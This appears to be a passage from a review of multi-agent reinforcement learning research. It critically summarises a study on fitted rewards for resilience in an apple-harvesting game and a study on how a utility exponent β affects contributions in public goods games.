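Rescaling rewards leaves the game's structure unchanged, but a sudden shortage or a malfunctioning agent alters the situation itself. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, tested whether learning agents can cope with such disruptions. Their resilience score compares disrupted episodes with undisturbed ones on four measures: apples eaten, apples remaining, inequality and the time between meals. A group scores well if it loses little at first and then recovers what it lost. (As printed, the formula counts the length of each phase twice and would give scores far above 1, so the program presumably uses averages.)

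The researchers recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a small grid with one apple tree. Halfway through each episode, the researchers removed some of the apples. They ranked the episodes by resilience and fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to the more resilient ones. New agents then trained on this shared reward plus a reward for the apples they ate themselves.

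Some fitted rewards produced high resilience scores because the agents ate very little, so the researchers also considered harvest size when choosing among 27 versions. The chosen version used six hand-picked features, including the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest apple.

Each 5,000-step episode of the main test had three disruptions. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to 3,900. Agents trained with the fitted reward ate the last apple in only 13.2% of 500 episodes. They also ate more apples and kept the supply going for longer than agents using any of the comparison methods. Their resilience scores were significantly higher than those of random agents and ordinary PPO agents, but not significantly higher than those of QMIX agents.

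In a larger test with four agents and one disruption, agents with the fitted reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, while PPO agents did so in 25. They also ate more apples, 22.9 compared with 16.7. But their average resilience score of 0.89 was not significantly higher than PPO's 0.81.

The study tests recovery, but it gives stronger evidence that the fitted reward prevents overharvesting than that it helps groups recover. A group that harvests carefully has more apples left when a disruption occurs, so it may last longer even if it doesn't adapt.

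### Attitudes to risk

An agent's willingness to contribute can also depend on how it values a return that it can't be sure of. In the four-player study described earlier, which dates from August 2024, Orzan and colleagues split each agent's return into its share of the pool, G, and the coins it kept, K. They then gave the agent the utility

u = G^β + K

At β = 1 this is the ordinary payoff. They call agents with β below 1 risk-averse and agents with β above 1 risk-seeking, because the share of the pool depends on the other players and on f, which the agent may not know.

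If everyone contributes e coins, each player gets ef from the pool, and if nobody contributes, each keeps e. When all players have the same β, they all prefer joint contribution if

(ef)^β > e

The learners played 10 rounds at a time with 4 coins per round, and the method applies the power to their expected total return. This makes β matter more than it would in a single round. The table gives the value that β must exceed for everyone to prefer joint contribution (own calculation, with later rounds discounted at 0.99):

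| f | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 6.5 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

An agent may prefer joint contribution and still choose not to contribute. In a single round with two players, an agent with β = 3 should contribute at f = 0.5 only if its partner contributes more than about 60% of the time. At f = 1.5, an agent with β = 2 should contribute whatever its partner does. The paper's text states the opposite for that case, but its table and formula both support contributing.

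In the four-player experiments, cooperation with β = 0.5 was much lower in every game, whether or not the agents' readings of f were noisy. A β of 0.5 is below every threshold in the ten-round column, so these agents prefer that nobody contributes, even at f = 6.5, where each would get 26 coins per round instead of 4 if all four contributed.

Agents with β of 2 or more cooperated much more than risk-neutral agents in every game, including noisy games with f below 4, where defecting is the dominant choice for a risk-neutral agent. At f = 0.5 the extra cooperation is wasteful. When agents with β = 2 knew that f was exactly 0.5, they settled on neither contributing nor defecting. Over ten rounds, such an agent does best by contributing throughout if the others all contribute, and by defecting if they all defect (own calculation).

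Orzan and colleagues also gave each agent its own β, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and no noise, agents still defected at f = 0.5 and 1.5, but they no longer settled on cooperation at 3.5 and 6.5. Larger standard deviations increased cooperation in every game. With a standard deviation of 3, about 37% of agents have a β above 2, even though the average agent is risk-neutral. Unless the program excluded negative values, another 37% have a negative β and would prefer a smaller share of the pool (own calculations). Noise increased cooperation in these mixed populations when f was low but made no difference in the cooperative games.

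β probably does not measure an attitude to risk. The power applies to the expected return, so an agent that is certain to get 6 coins from the pool has the same utility as one with an even chance of getting 0 or 12. In effect, β changes how much the agent values a large share of the pool, which is why it affects behaviour even when f is known.

The effect also depends on the unit of payment. If 4 coins counted as one unit, the single-round condition would become f^β > 1, and every agent with a positive β would prefer joint contribution whenever f is above 1. Rescaling the payoffs would therefore change these agents' preferences without changing the game.
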